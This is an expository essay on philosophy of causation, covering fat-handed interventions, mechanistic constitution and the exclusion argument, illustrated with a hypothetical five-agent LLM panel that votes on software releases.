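# Group-level interventions on multi-agent AI systems and the fat-handedness problem

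## AI collectives, group attitudes and interventions

An AI collective is a set of AI agents that interact or pool their outputs so that the system answers or acts as a whole. Developers build most such systems from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text, and give each agent some means of acting, such as running code or searching files. A group-level intervention changes something the agents share to alter what the collective as a whole believes, wants or decides. Philosophers of causation ask whether such a change acts on the collective's belief or decision, or only on many agents at once. They call a manipulation "fat-handed" if it changes its target and also, independently of the target, something else that may affect the outcome. The fat-handedness problem is the suspicion that every attempt to intervene on a group's attitude is fat-handed.

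Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that LLM collectives are already used in scientific research, software engineering, healthcare and financial analysis. They also cite a simulation system that supports millions of agents. They describe each agent by its underlying model's parameters, its memory, its tools and its role. A developer can make any of these the same across the collective or different for each member.

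### What the agents share

Consider a software company that lets a panel of five agents decide whether to release its updates. The agents share a system prompt, a text that the operator places before every task and that each agent treats as its instructions. In this example, the instruction is to approve an update unless the agent finds a serious defect. The agents also share a memory that all five can read and write, which holds test results, reports of past failures and the panel's earlier verdicts. An aggregation rule, here majority vote, is the function that turns the members' outputs into the collective's output. Let vᵢ = 1 if agent i votes to approve and vᵢ = 0 if it votes to reject. The panel approves exactly when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 3. A release system then ships the update if the panel approved it and holds it back otherwise.

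The prompt and the memory affect the agents before they vote. The rule operates on the votes afterwards, and the agents don't need to know what it is. The member states come in between, and consist of what each agent represents, prefers or votes for at a given time. Agents with the same prompt and memory can still disagree, because LLMs usually generate text with some randomness and because one agent may have looked at a part of the code that another skipped.

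Members of real collectives often discuss questions with each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three LLM agents debated moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected on them privately. The groups gave more utilitarian judgments than single models, and the paper concludes that aligning each model separately will not guarantee an aligned group. This is one reason to ask about the attitudes of a collective as well as those of its members.

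### Group attitudes

A group attitude is a belief, goal or judgment ascribed to a collective as a whole and not to any one member. Such ascriptions are common for human groups (the court holds that the contract is void, the company wants to enter a new market), and the usual defence of them is functionalist. On a functional account, a belief is whatever state of a system represents its surroundings so as to guide what the system does, and a goal is whatever state sets the target for those actions. The account does not refer to neurons or consciousness. The philosopher Christian List applies it to organizations in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014). He identifies their beliefs and desires with the configurations of members and processes that play these guiding roles. On this account, the panel judges an update fit for release if one of its states guides action as such a judgment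 would. A verdict of "approve" appears to qualify, since the update ships because of it, even if outvoted agents recorded doubts.

List developed the theory behind this with Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and that can act on its environment on the basis of both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's version "the most systematic recent account" of collective agency. Pettit (2023) has since distinguished five elements of group agency, but the three conditions remain the common starting point. List accepts that even a thermostat might trivially meet them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that agency can run on biological, electronic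 or social "hardware", and that a company is in effect an artificial intelligence of the social sort. A panel of LLM agents would run on both electronic and social hardware.

List distinguishes aggregate attitudes, which summarize what a group's members think, from corporate attitudes, which an organized group holds as an agent in its own right. If someone polled the five agents and nothing depended on the result, the majority opinion would be only an aggregate attitude. A corporate attitude must guide the group's actions. It must also fit reasonably well with the group's other attitudes, because there is no reason to call a system an agent if its behaviour makes no sense in terms of beliefs and goals.

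Majority voting can fail the second requirement. Suppose the panel votes on whether the code is correct, whether the update is urgent, and whether both are true. Two agents accept both claims, one accepts only that the code is correct, one accepts only that the update is urgent, and the fifth accepts neither. The first two claims each pass by three votes to two, but their conjunction fails by the same margin, so the panel's attitudes are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. List and Pettit showed that, except in special cases, no aggregation rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group attitudes while making the group's attitude to each proposition depend only on the members' attitudes to that proposition. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes depart from the majority view, for instance by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion. Its attitude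 to the conclusion may then differ from that of most members, which is List's main reason for denying that corporate attitudes reduce to individual ones in any simple way.

By this standard, a panel that answers a single yes-or-no question is a modest case of group agency. Its verdict guides action, because the company built a release system around it, but the verdict is also a simple function of five votes. The common memory brings the panel somewhat closer to agency, since earlier verdicts stay on record and can inform later ones.

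Sceptics regard all of this as shorthand. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, wrote in 1975 that ascriptions of mental states to groups are "plainly metaphorical" and describe the members indirectly. List replies with an indispensability argument. If social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to think they are agents, just as gravity's usefulness in explaining falling bodies is a reason to believe in gravity.

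Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, disputes the premise that the ascription is indispensable. He grants that majorities can be inconsistent and that groups must then form judgments few members share. But he argues that individuals still control the result, because some of them decide which propositions come to a vote and any of them can misreport a judgment to steer the outcome. He concludes that an explanation of what the group does must include the members' motives, and that a group mind adds nothing to such an explanation. How far this applies to AI collectives depends on their design. Agents that have no stake in the outcome and cannot see one another's votes have little reason to vote strategically. In the panel, the engineer who decides what the agents vote on still has the power to set the agenda.

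Elsewhere Moen disputes that ascribing agency to groups helps anyone predict their behaviour, a claim that can be tested. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when its behaviour can be predicted by treating its members' joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is the actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning. The actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, while the critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. Neither part maximizes the reward itself, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that modelling the pair as a single reward-maximizing agent correctly predicts how it responds to interventions.

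They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that set their pollution levels by vote. They altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by modelling each country as a single agent. Compared with a baseline that assumed no change, the model cut prediction error by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when each country adopted the median of its citizens' votes. It did 9.3% worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen dictated the level. The simulation is a proof of concept, and its design favours the model somewhat, since the countries' utility functions have the same mathematical form as the citizens'. A random dictator would also be hard to predict on any theory. Still, the result counts against the blanket claim that treating groups as agents has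 no predictive use, and it suggests that the accuracy of such predictions depends a good deal on the aggregation rule.

It does not refute the view that the group is a fiction, because Moen allows that fictions can be useful. We can also ask the causal question without first settling whether the group is real. A realist will want to know whether the panel's judgment causes the release, and a sceptic will say that "the panel's judgment" is only a name for the votes, but both need to explain how the judgment relates to the votes.

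### Supervenience and realization

That relation is usually called supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another, the supervenience base, if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supervenience*). The same encyclopedia's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless something changes about some of its members, such as their beliefs or their relations to one another.

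A panel's verdict does not supervene on its members' votes alone. Three votes in favour and two against mean "approve" under majority rule and "reject" under a rule that requires unanimity. List makes the general point that aggregate attitudes supervene on individual ones only relative to a given aggregation rule. The supervenience base of the panel's verdict therefore consists of the five votes together with the rule, and the votes determine the verdict once the rule is fixed.

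A realization is an arrangement of the base that makes the higher-level fact hold. Five agents with two options each have 2⁵ = 32 possible vote profiles, and under majority rule 16 of these yield "approve".

| Votes to approve | Number of profiles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Approve |
| 4 | 5 | Approve |
| 3 | 10 | Approve |
| 2 | 10 | Reject |
| 1 | 5 | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | Reject |

The verdict cannot change unless at least one vote changes, but votes can change without changing the verdict, as when a unanimous panel loses one supporter. Ten of the 16 approving profiles are one vote away from rejection, while the unanimous profile is three votes away. Each vote can also be realized in many ways, which differ in what the agent read, what it wrote while reasoning and the numerical activity inside its model. Someone who knows only that the panel approved therefore knows very little about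 the state of its members.

Supervenience is also different from causation. An alarming test result may cause an agent to vote "reject", but three votes to approve constitute a majority under the rule rather than cause one. The term means only that two sets of facts vary together, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that it might merely indicate a relation of determination without being one. For the panel, the aggregation rule supplies that relation by specifying how votes make a verdict. It is still disputed whether the verdict causes anything beyond what the votes cause, which a well-known objection, the exclusion argument, denies.

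### Interventions

The theory of causation that most directly suits an engineer's question starts from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". A falling barometer reading is a good sign of a storm but not a cause of it, because pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. A later edition of the entry discusses modern "interventionist" versions of the theory under the names of Judea Pearl and James Woodward. These versions make the theory more exact by restricting which manipulations count. An intervention is a manipulation of one variable that can show whether that variable causes another, because any effect it has on the second variable goes through the first.

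The restriction matters in practice for research on AI collectives. Adding agents to a system also increases the computation it uses, so any improvement may come from the extra computation alone rather than from cooperation. Fan and colleagues argue that the field routinely confuses the two. They propose dividing the collective's performance by the best performance a single agent achieves with the same computational budget, a ratio they call collaboration gain. Only a ratio above 1 is evidence that working together helped.

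A clean manipulation of a single panel member is easy to describe. Jørgensen and colleagues use the standard notion of a hard intervention, which replaces the function that normally determines a variable with a fixed value. An engineer could disconnect the third agent's reasoning from its ballot and set the ballot to "reject" without changing the other four. If the panel had been about to approve the update by three to two, with the third agent in the majority, the update is now not released, and the engineer learns that this vote made a difference to the release.

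Engineers who maintain a collective seldom change one vote at a time and instead edit what the agents share. Suppose a panel has approved an update by four votes to one under the instruction to approve unless there is a serious defect. The engineer rewrites the system prompt to tell the agents to reject unless they can rule out a serious defect, then runs the panel again on the same update. The vote is now four to one against, and the release system holds the update back. All five agents read the new prompt, at least three changed their votes, and the rewording may have altered much else in how each agent reasoned about the code. So although it would be natural to report that the engineer changed the panel's mind, this raises the question of whether the engineer intervened on the panel's judgment or on five agents at once.

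## What makes an intervention fat-handed

We need an exact account of interventions to decide what the engineer intervened on by rewriting the prompt. Most of the debate relies on two definitions from James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), one of causation (M) and one of the manipulations that can reveal it (IV).

### Woodward's definitions

Both definitions relate variables. For the panel, let v₁ to v₅ be the five votes, and let R = 1 if the update ships and R = 0 if the release system holds it back.

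According to (M), X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or its probability distribution) while all other variables in V stay fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes runs from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables outside the chain stay fixed.

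In the set that contains the five votes and R, the third agent's vote is a direct cause of the release. If two of the other votes are fixed at "approve" and two at "reject", changing v₃ from 1 to 0 changes R from 1 to 0. One such arrangement is enough under (M), which concerns what causes what in general, so v₃ counts as a cause of R even though changing it would not change R when the panel is unanimous.

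(IV) says which manipulations qualify. A variable I counts as an intervention variable for X with respect to Y exactly when it meets four conditions. Suppose that I is an override switch that sets the third agent's ballot to "reject", that X is the ballot, and that Y is the release:

- (i) I causes X. Flipping the switch must change the ballot.
- (ii) I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X. While the override is on, nothing that the agent reads or reasons affects its ballot. A note urging the agent to reject would fail this condition, because the agent's own view of the code would still influence its vote.
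- (iii) Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The override fails if it also writes "vote overridden" into the common memory and the other agents read this before they vote.
- (iv) I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y along a path that does not go through X. Suppose the engineer uses the override only after alarming test results, which also make the other four agents more likely to reject. Updates with an override will then ship less often, even if the third vote never makes a difference.

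An intervention is an event in which I takes a value that causes X to take some value. Experimenters most easily violate conditions (iii) and (iv). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the third with a placebo effect, in which patients recover because someone gave them a drug, although the drug itself does nothing. Its barometer example can be adapted to illustrate the fourth. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms as well as before.

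(M) defines causes in terms of interventions, which (IV) defines in terms of causes, so they cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. They can still be informative, because an engineer can learn that the switch sets the ballot before knowing whether the ballot affects the release.

(M) and (IV) also differ in that (M) is relative to a chosen set of variables and (IV) is not, a difference that Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, thinks philosophers too often neglect. An engineer therefore cannot make a manipulation clean by leaving a variable out of the model. If the override reaches the release through the common memory, it fails condition (iii) whether or not the model includes the memory.

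### Three things that "fat-handed" can mean

Woodward calls an intervention fat-handed if it also affects variables that are not on the route from I through X to Y but that do affect Y. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* takes this wording from a 2008 paper by Woodward. Such a manipulation violates condition (iii), so strictly speaking it is not an intervention under (IV), but the phrase "fat-handed intervention" has remained in use.

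The term "fat-handed" covers three quite different situations. To tell them apart, let G be the panel's verdict, with G = 1 for "approve" and G = 0 for "reject".

The easiest case to understand is an ordinary side effect, as with the placebo. Suppose an on-call engineer reads the comments that the agents write alongside their votes and can stop a release by hand. The new prompt changes the verdict, but it also makes the comments gloomier. If the update does not ship, nobody can tell from this alone whether the verdict or the comments were the cause. The remedy is to hide the comments from the engineer and run the panel again.

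A manipulation can also change two levels at once, the group attitude and its supervenience base. As long as the aggregation rule stays the same, anything that changes the verdict also changes a vote, however much the technique improves. For this reason Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, distinguish fat-handedness that happens to occur from fat-handedness that is metaphysically necessary. A drug and the patient's expectations are rival explanations of a recovery, and each could be present without the other. The verdict and the votes are not independent in this way. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) similarly adapts the interventionist framework to supervenience by letting an intervention change the target's base as well as the target.

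Finally, a manipulation can change many members at once. If the engineer wants to know what the third agent's vote does, the new prompt is a poor instrument because it also reaches the other four agents, whose votes affect the release without going through v₃. This is not a fault when the target is G, because the other four votes belong to G's base. When the target is v₃, the engineer can avoid the fault by giving the new prompt only to the third agent.

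Rewriting the shared prompt does all of this together. In the earlier example, it changed the verdict, at least three votes and, if the on-call engineer was reading, the comments. An engineer can repair two of these faults by hiding the comments and giving the new prompt to only one agent. Nobody can repair the third, because any change in the verdict still comes with a change in the votes, so the intervention still changes two levels at once.

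### Ambiguous manipulations

A coarse variable such as a verdict raises another difficulty, which is easy to confuse with fat-handedness. Spirtes and Scheines introduce it in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical example. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower the total. They don't know that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. The diets differ in how much they lower each kind, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

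Spirtes and Scheines attach numbers to a simple version in which each kind is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Raising a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.1 if the doctor raises HDL, but doubles it to 0.8 if the doctor raises LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

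Observing more patients would not help. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of those with a medium total have heart disease. Neither way of setting the total to medium would produce that figure. A randomized trial would mislead in a different way. Its single result would depend on which drug the researchers had used to change the total, and nothing in the data would reveal this. Spirtes and Scheines suggest giving the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.8, or simply answering "can't tell".

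Changing the total always means changing HDL or LDL, so this manipulation is also fat-handed in the two-level sense. However, a manipulation can be fat-handed in this sense without being ambiguous. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total and is 0.3 at the medium level, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium still changes the base, but it now has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. Whether a manipulation is ambiguous therefore depends on the outcome being considered, and on whether that outcome responds to anything in the base beyond the value of the coarse variable.

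"Make the panel approve" has the same structure as the cholesterol example, with 16 vote profiles in place of two kinds of cholesterol. It has a definite effect on tonight's release, because the release system responds only to the verdict, but its effect on next week's vote may depend on which vote profile produced the approval. A three-to-two approval leaves two agents' objections in the common memory, where all five agents will read them before judging the next update, while a unanimous approval leaves none.

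### Fat-handedness as a test for parts

Philosophers of science who study mechanisms have used the two-level problem to ask which processes inside a system make up a given behaviour, or in their terms, constitute a phenomenon. When a mouse finds its way through a water maze, for example, its hippocampus generates spatial maps and its heart beats. Generating the maps is part of navigating, but the heartbeat only keeps the mouse alive.

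Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a criterion for such cases in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). The activity of a part is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of the whole if one can change the whole by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the whole. Craver took the notion of intervention from Woodward.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that this combination does not work. One of their examples is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The folding supervenes on these events, so a touch that makes the leaves fold must also change something in the cells. The folding does not cause that change, because the change is part of the folding and overlaps with it in space and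 time. The touch therefore affects the folding and the cells along separate paths, which violates condition (iii). The same is true of every other cause of the folding. Nobody can intervene on the folding to see what it does to the parts, so by Craver's criterion the folding would have no parts.

Woodward's revised definition removes the contradiction once Baumgartner and Gebharter add the requirement that a cause must at least sometimes change before its effect. But if touching the plant changes both the folding and the potassium, the correlation between them can't show whether the potassium release is part of the folding or the two merely have a common cause, because both models predict the same correlations.

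Searching for further causes of the folding helps tell the models apart. If the folding and the events in the cells were merely two effects of a common cause, someone should eventually find a way to fold the leaves without disturbing the cells, but no one ever will if those events make up the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter turn this difference into their fat-handedness criterion, which a set of parts and a phenomenon satisfy if and only if every intervention on the phenomenon is a common cause of the phenomenon and of at least one part in the set. Their full condition for constitutive relevance combines this criterion with mutual manipulability. Because the criterion covers every intervention, no number of experiments can prove that it holds, but each failure to find an exception makes constitution a better explanation.

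On the panel, the five votes, which are the obvious candidates, fail the criterion on their own. A new prompt, a false entry in the memory and an override switch can each change the verdict, and each does so by changing votes. But replacing majority rule with unanimity can change the verdict while leaving every vote as it was, so the set passes only when it also includes the aggregation rule. This larger set matches the supervenience base described earlier, but an engineer who did not know how the panel worked could find it by experiment.

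One of Krickel's objections is that the criterion cannot exclude irrelevant parts. Suppose someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windshield. The windshield doesn't help make the car drive, but the criterion applies to sets, and a set that contains all the real constituents still passes with the windshield added. An engineer could similarly add the length of the third agent's comment to the set of votes and notice nothing wrong.

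Krickel also observes that if every permitted manipulation acts on both levels at once, the distinction between top-down and bottom-up experiments disappears. In an AI collective, a new prompt and an override of one ballot both change votes, and both change the verdict if they change enough votes. Calling the prompt a group-level intervention can therefore only mean that the engineer edits something the agents share, since the prompt cannot change the verdict without changing votes.

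A stricter criterion would also require the reverse, that every intervention on a part changes the whole. Krickel attributes this version to Felipe Romero, who used fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015). Krickel objects that the stricter criterion leaves no room for multiple realization, the possibility that different states of the parts make up the same state of the whole. A unanimous panel that loses one supporter still approves, so under the stricter criterion this supporter's vote would wrongly count as no part of the verdict.

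### Changing one thing on each level

The hammer is a bad instrument because it hits many things on the same level, not because it acts on both the car and its parts. A better remedy is therefore to require precision within each level. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel propose this in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, while accepting that manipulations of a whole are always fat-handed across levels. A manipulation of a part is horizontally surgical with respect to a phenomenon if it meets three conditions: it causes a change in the part; if it changes both the part and the phenomenon, it changes them simultaneously; and it directly causes a change in at most one thing on each level below the phenomenon.

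An electronic amplifier shows why they need the last two conditions. When a signal passes through the amplifier's first transistor, the output rises and the transistor's heat sink warms up. The heat sink contributes nothing to the amplification. It changes only because the transistor does, and slightly later, so the simultaneity requirement excludes it. A second heat sink has come loose and does nothing. A hammer blow could destroy it and the transistor together, stopping the amplification at that moment, but the blow would hit two things on the same level, so the other condition excludes this heat sink.

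Baumgartner and colleagues prove that if a single horizontally surgical intervention changes both a part and the phenomenon, the part is a constituent. The proof assumes that every change in a phenomenon comes with a simultaneous change in some constituent on each lower level, and that simultaneous changes do not cause one another. It works by contradiction. Suppose that, on the panel with the rule fixed, a horizontally surgical manipulation changes the verdict and, at the same moment, the length of the third agent's comment, which is not a constituent of the verdict. The verdict cannot change unless a vote changes at that moment too. The vote and the comment changed simultaneously, so neither caused the other, and the manipulation must have acted on both directly. It therefore changed two things on one level, which means it was not horizontally surgical.

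Whether one vote can change the verdict depends on the state of the panel:

| Votes (approve–reject) | Manipulation | New votes | Verdict changes? | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | Flip one approving vote | 2–3 | Yes | 1 |
| 3–2 | Flip one rejecting vote | 4–1 | No | 1 |
| 5–0 | Flip one approving vote | 4–1 | No | 1 |
| 5–0 | Flip three approving votes | 2–3 | Yes | 3 |

When a five-agent panel approves by three votes to two, overriding one approving vote is horizontally surgical and changes the verdict, so that vote is a constituent. When the panel approves unanimously, changing the verdict requires flipping three votes, which is no longer horizontally surgical. In general, if *n* agents approve, where *n* is at least three, the panel rejects only after *n* − 2 flips. Each agent's vote is still relevant when the panel is unanimous, because the condition requires only that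 a suitable intervention be possible. For each agent, one is possible whenever the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes.

"Verdict" here must mean the fact that at least three ballots are marked "approve". If the software counts the ballots and then records the result, the record is an ordinary effect of the votes, and an engineer could change it without changing any votes.

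The shared prompt almost never passes this test because it changes too many votes at once. It could pass only if the panel stood at three to two and the new wording happened to change one approving vote and nothing else on that level. Even overriding a single ballot passes only if we treat its effects at each finer level, down to the stored bits, as one change. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that suitable interventions may not exist for every constituent, just as nobody can cleanly intervene on the moon to test its effect on the tides. They therefore offer the condition as sufficient and only tentatively suggest that it might also be necessary.

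### The dispute over experiments between levels

Craver and colleagues accept much of the criticism of mutual manipulability. They agree that wholes and their parts do not cause changes in each other, and that nobody can surgically intervene on a whole with respect to its parts. But they deny that scientists who experiment across levels attempt such interventions. On their account, a phenomenon is a process that runs from an input to an output, and in each experiment scientists intervene at some stage of it.

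Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. A "top-down" experiment tests whether touching the head makes a certain neuron fire as the worm retreats. One "bottom-up" experiment tests whether the worm still retreats from a touch when the neuron is disabled. Another tests whether stimulating the neuron directly makes the worm retreat. Each is an ordinary causal experiment on events that happen one after another. If all three succeed, the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat, and in their view that is what it means to be a constituent.

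They add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but it would be a mistake to infer that the neuron's death is part of how worms respond to brushing.

The panel's input is the submission of an update, and its output is the update's release. The engineer submits a sound update and records that the third agent approves it and that it ships. The engineer then tests the third agent's approval with the other four agents split two to two, and finds that the update does not ship when the approval is blocked and does ship when it is forced. None of these steps requires intervening on the panel's verdict.

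The experiments can miss constituents, as Craver and colleagues acknowledge. People have two kidneys, and removing one makes no difference to the concentration of the blood if the other takes over. A panel that votes five to nothing is redundant in the same way, since it still approves after the engineer blocks any one vote. The experiments also miss stable structures. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Nobody can ride without it, but pedalling doesn't change it and stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle. The panel's aggregation rule is similar, because no update changes it but there would be no verdict without it.

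Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this abandons the purpose of mutual manipulability. Craver wanted a relation that differs from causation and separates the constituents of a phenomenon from everything else. The new experiments find ordinary causes between an input and an output, and a part that fails them may still be a constituent.

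They also argue that the experiments do not manipulate the phenomenon. In the worm's case, the phenomenon is the way its movements depend on touches. Touching its head supplies an input, but changing that dependence would require something like rewiring its brain. How strongly this objection applies to AI collectives depends on the group attitude in question. If it is the panel's verdict on one update, the experiments show quite well how each agent contributes to it. If it is a standing attitude, such as the panel's caution about defects, submitting a different update only gives the panel something new to be cautious about. An engineer who wants a more cautious panel has to change how it responds, by editing the prompt, the memory or the rule, and none of the three experiments involves such a change.

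Baumgartner and Casini also construct a counterexample, restated here for a panel with three configurations. In the first, the third agent approves everything, and an update ships only if both this agent and the rest of the panel approve. In the second, the third agent never approves on its own, but its approval would be enough to ship an update. In the third, it approves exactly the sound updates, but the release system ignores its vote. Blocking the agent stops a release in the first configuration, forcing its approval produces one in the second, and in the third it approves a sound update that ships. All three experiments succeed, but the third agent noticing that an update is sound does not cause the update to ship in any of the configurations.

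This objection is less damaging than it looks, because each configuration on its own fails at least one of the experiments. Craver and colleagues could answer it by requiring that all three experiments take place under the same conditions. The bottom bracket is harder for them because, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, pedalling has no effect on it, so it cannot lie causally between pedalling and moving. If standing conditions count as constituents anyway, then gravity and the oxygen in the air are constituents of cycling. Craver and colleagues could count only parts of the bicycle, but they designed their account to do without the acting whole. They would face the same choice over the aggregation rule.

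The No De-Coupling theory, the alternative that Baumgartner and Casini defend, treats fat-handedness as the defining mark of constitution. A phenomenon's constituents are a set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, however many further causes researchers discover. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any member would break this connection. Minimality excludes Krickel's windshield. In the panel example, it also excludes the length of a comment, because the votes and the rule already account for every change in the verdict. The third agent's vote belongs in the set because, at three to two, overriding that vote alone would change the verdict without changing anything else in the set. On this theory, an engineer who can never change the verdict without changing a vote or the rule has found the verdict's constituents.

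## The argument that nobody can intervene on a group attitude

If nobody can change the panel's verdict without changing a vote or the aggregation rule, perhaps the votes and the rule cause all the effects we attribute to the verdict, and the verdict itself causes nothing. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem, because the lower-level cause seems to exclude the higher-level one. It began as a problem about minds and brains.

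### From minds to groups

The standard argument comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose someone decides to wave and her arm goes up. The decision supervenes on a state of her brain but, on the view Kim attacks, is not identical to it. Kim assumes causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so the brain state is enough to raise the arm. If the decision also raised it, the movement would have two causes, and so would every other movement anyone decides to make. Kim finds this implausible because two causes that overdetermine an effect ordinarily reach it by separate paths, and a decision has no path separate from that of its brain state. He concludes that the decision does not raise the arm.

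List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, describe their field as divided between individualists, who explain political events by individuals and their interactions, and holists, who think that states, institutions or cultures matter in their own right. The exclusion argument also applies to this old dispute, where it favours the individualists. For social facts, its first premise is that the individual level is causally closed, meaning that every social event with a cause has a sufficient cause in what individuals think and do. The exclusion principle adds that an event with a sufficient cause has no further cause that supervenes on that one. If enough legislators vote to bring down a government, the legislature's loss of confidence is therefore not a further cause of the government's fall. List and Spiekermann resist this conclusion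 where a social regularity holds however individuals realize it.

Weslake (2024) points out in *Exclusion Excluded* that if a sufficient cause ruled out every other cause, there could be no causal chains. For example, an alarming test result can cause the votes that hold back an update, and it is still a cause of that outcome even though the votes suffice for it. Weslake therefore exempts causes on the same chain from the exclusion principle. The exemption does not cover the panel's verdict, which is neither a cause nor an effect of the votes.

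Causal closure is also harder to defend for individuals than for physics. A server failure can hold back an update no matter how the agents vote, so what happens to the update doesn't always have a sufficient cause among the agents. Kim's argument is therefore weaker against group attitudes than against mental states.

### Baumgartner's version

A later argument does without closure. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, derives exclusion from Woodward's definitions (M) and (IV), which several philosophers had hoped would defeat it. With the panel's verdict in place of the mental state, and the aggregation rule fixed, it goes as follows:

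1. The verdict supervenes on the votes without being identical to them. Supervenience is not causation, so neither causes the other, but the verdict cannot change unless the votes do.
2. The votes cause the release.
3. Since the votes do not cause the verdict, they reach the release by a path that does not run through the verdict.
4. By (M), the verdict causes the release only if an intervention on the verdict with respect to the release is possible.
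5. By condition (iv) of (IV), such an intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of the release that acts along a path avoiding the verdict. The votes are such a cause.
6. Anything that changes the verdict also changes the votes, so nothing can meet this condition.
7. The verdict therefore does not cause the release.

Suppose the panel has approved an update by three votes to two. To test the verdict, an engineer would have to change it to a rejection without changing any votes. This is impossible, because under majority rule a three-to-two vote in favour is an approval. For the same reason, the engineer cannot meet the further requirement in (M) to hold the votes fixed while changing the verdict.

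This conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about intervening. In one of Baumgartner's examples, an investor reaches for the phone because he believes that speculative assets promise high profits, and his muscles relax when someone tells him about a credit crunch. Under (IV), telling him is not an intervention on his belief, though it looks like one, because the news also changes his brain state, which is another cause of what his muscles do. Likewise, an engineer who rewrites the panel's shared prompt does not intervene on the panel's attitude under (IV).

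Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, he holds that science has to settle whether higher-level states have lower-level effects, and that philosophical argument cannot settle it in advance. He claims to prove only that, given that the votes cause the release, three claims are inconsistent: Woodward's definitions are correct, the verdict supervenes on the votes without being identical to them, and the verdict causes the release.

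### Why it needs less than Kim's argument

Kim has to deny that effects regularly have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner does not, because interventionism allows this. He gives the example of a neuron A that makes neurons B and C fire, either of which is enough to make D fire. Whenever A fires, B and C overdetermine the firing of D. Standard probabilistic theories of causation have trouble here, because once we know that C fired, learning about B tells us nothing more about D:

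P(D | B) = P(D | C) = P(D | B and C) = 1.

An experimenter, however, can silence C and stimulate B, and D will fire. The experimenter can then silence B and stimulate C, and D will fire again. By (M), both are causes. Similarly, each vote of a unanimous panel counts as a cause, even though five approvals are more than the release needs. Interventionism allows two causes to share an effect as long as someone can change each without changing the other, but no one can do that with the votes and the verdict.

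Baumgartner's argument also does not require the votes to be sufficient for the release. Suppose a fault in the release system stops one approved update in ten from shipping. Kim's argument no longer applies, because the agents' approval does not guarantee a release, but Baumgartner's does, because the votes still affect the probability of one. The server failure that undermined closure for individuals does not affect Baumgartner's argument either.

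Baumgartner's argument covers only effects that the votes also cause. He notes that it leaves room for one higher-level state to cause another, so tonight's verdict could cause next week's verdict, provided that tonight's votes do not. It is hard to believe that the votes have no such effect when the panel's agents read one another's past votes in the common memory.

### Testing the premises

A new aggregation rule can change the verdict without changing a vote, but the argument still applies if "the votes" is replaced with "the votes and the rule" in every step. The rule is part of the verdict's base and affects the release just as the votes do, so changing the rule is no more independent of the base than changing the votes.

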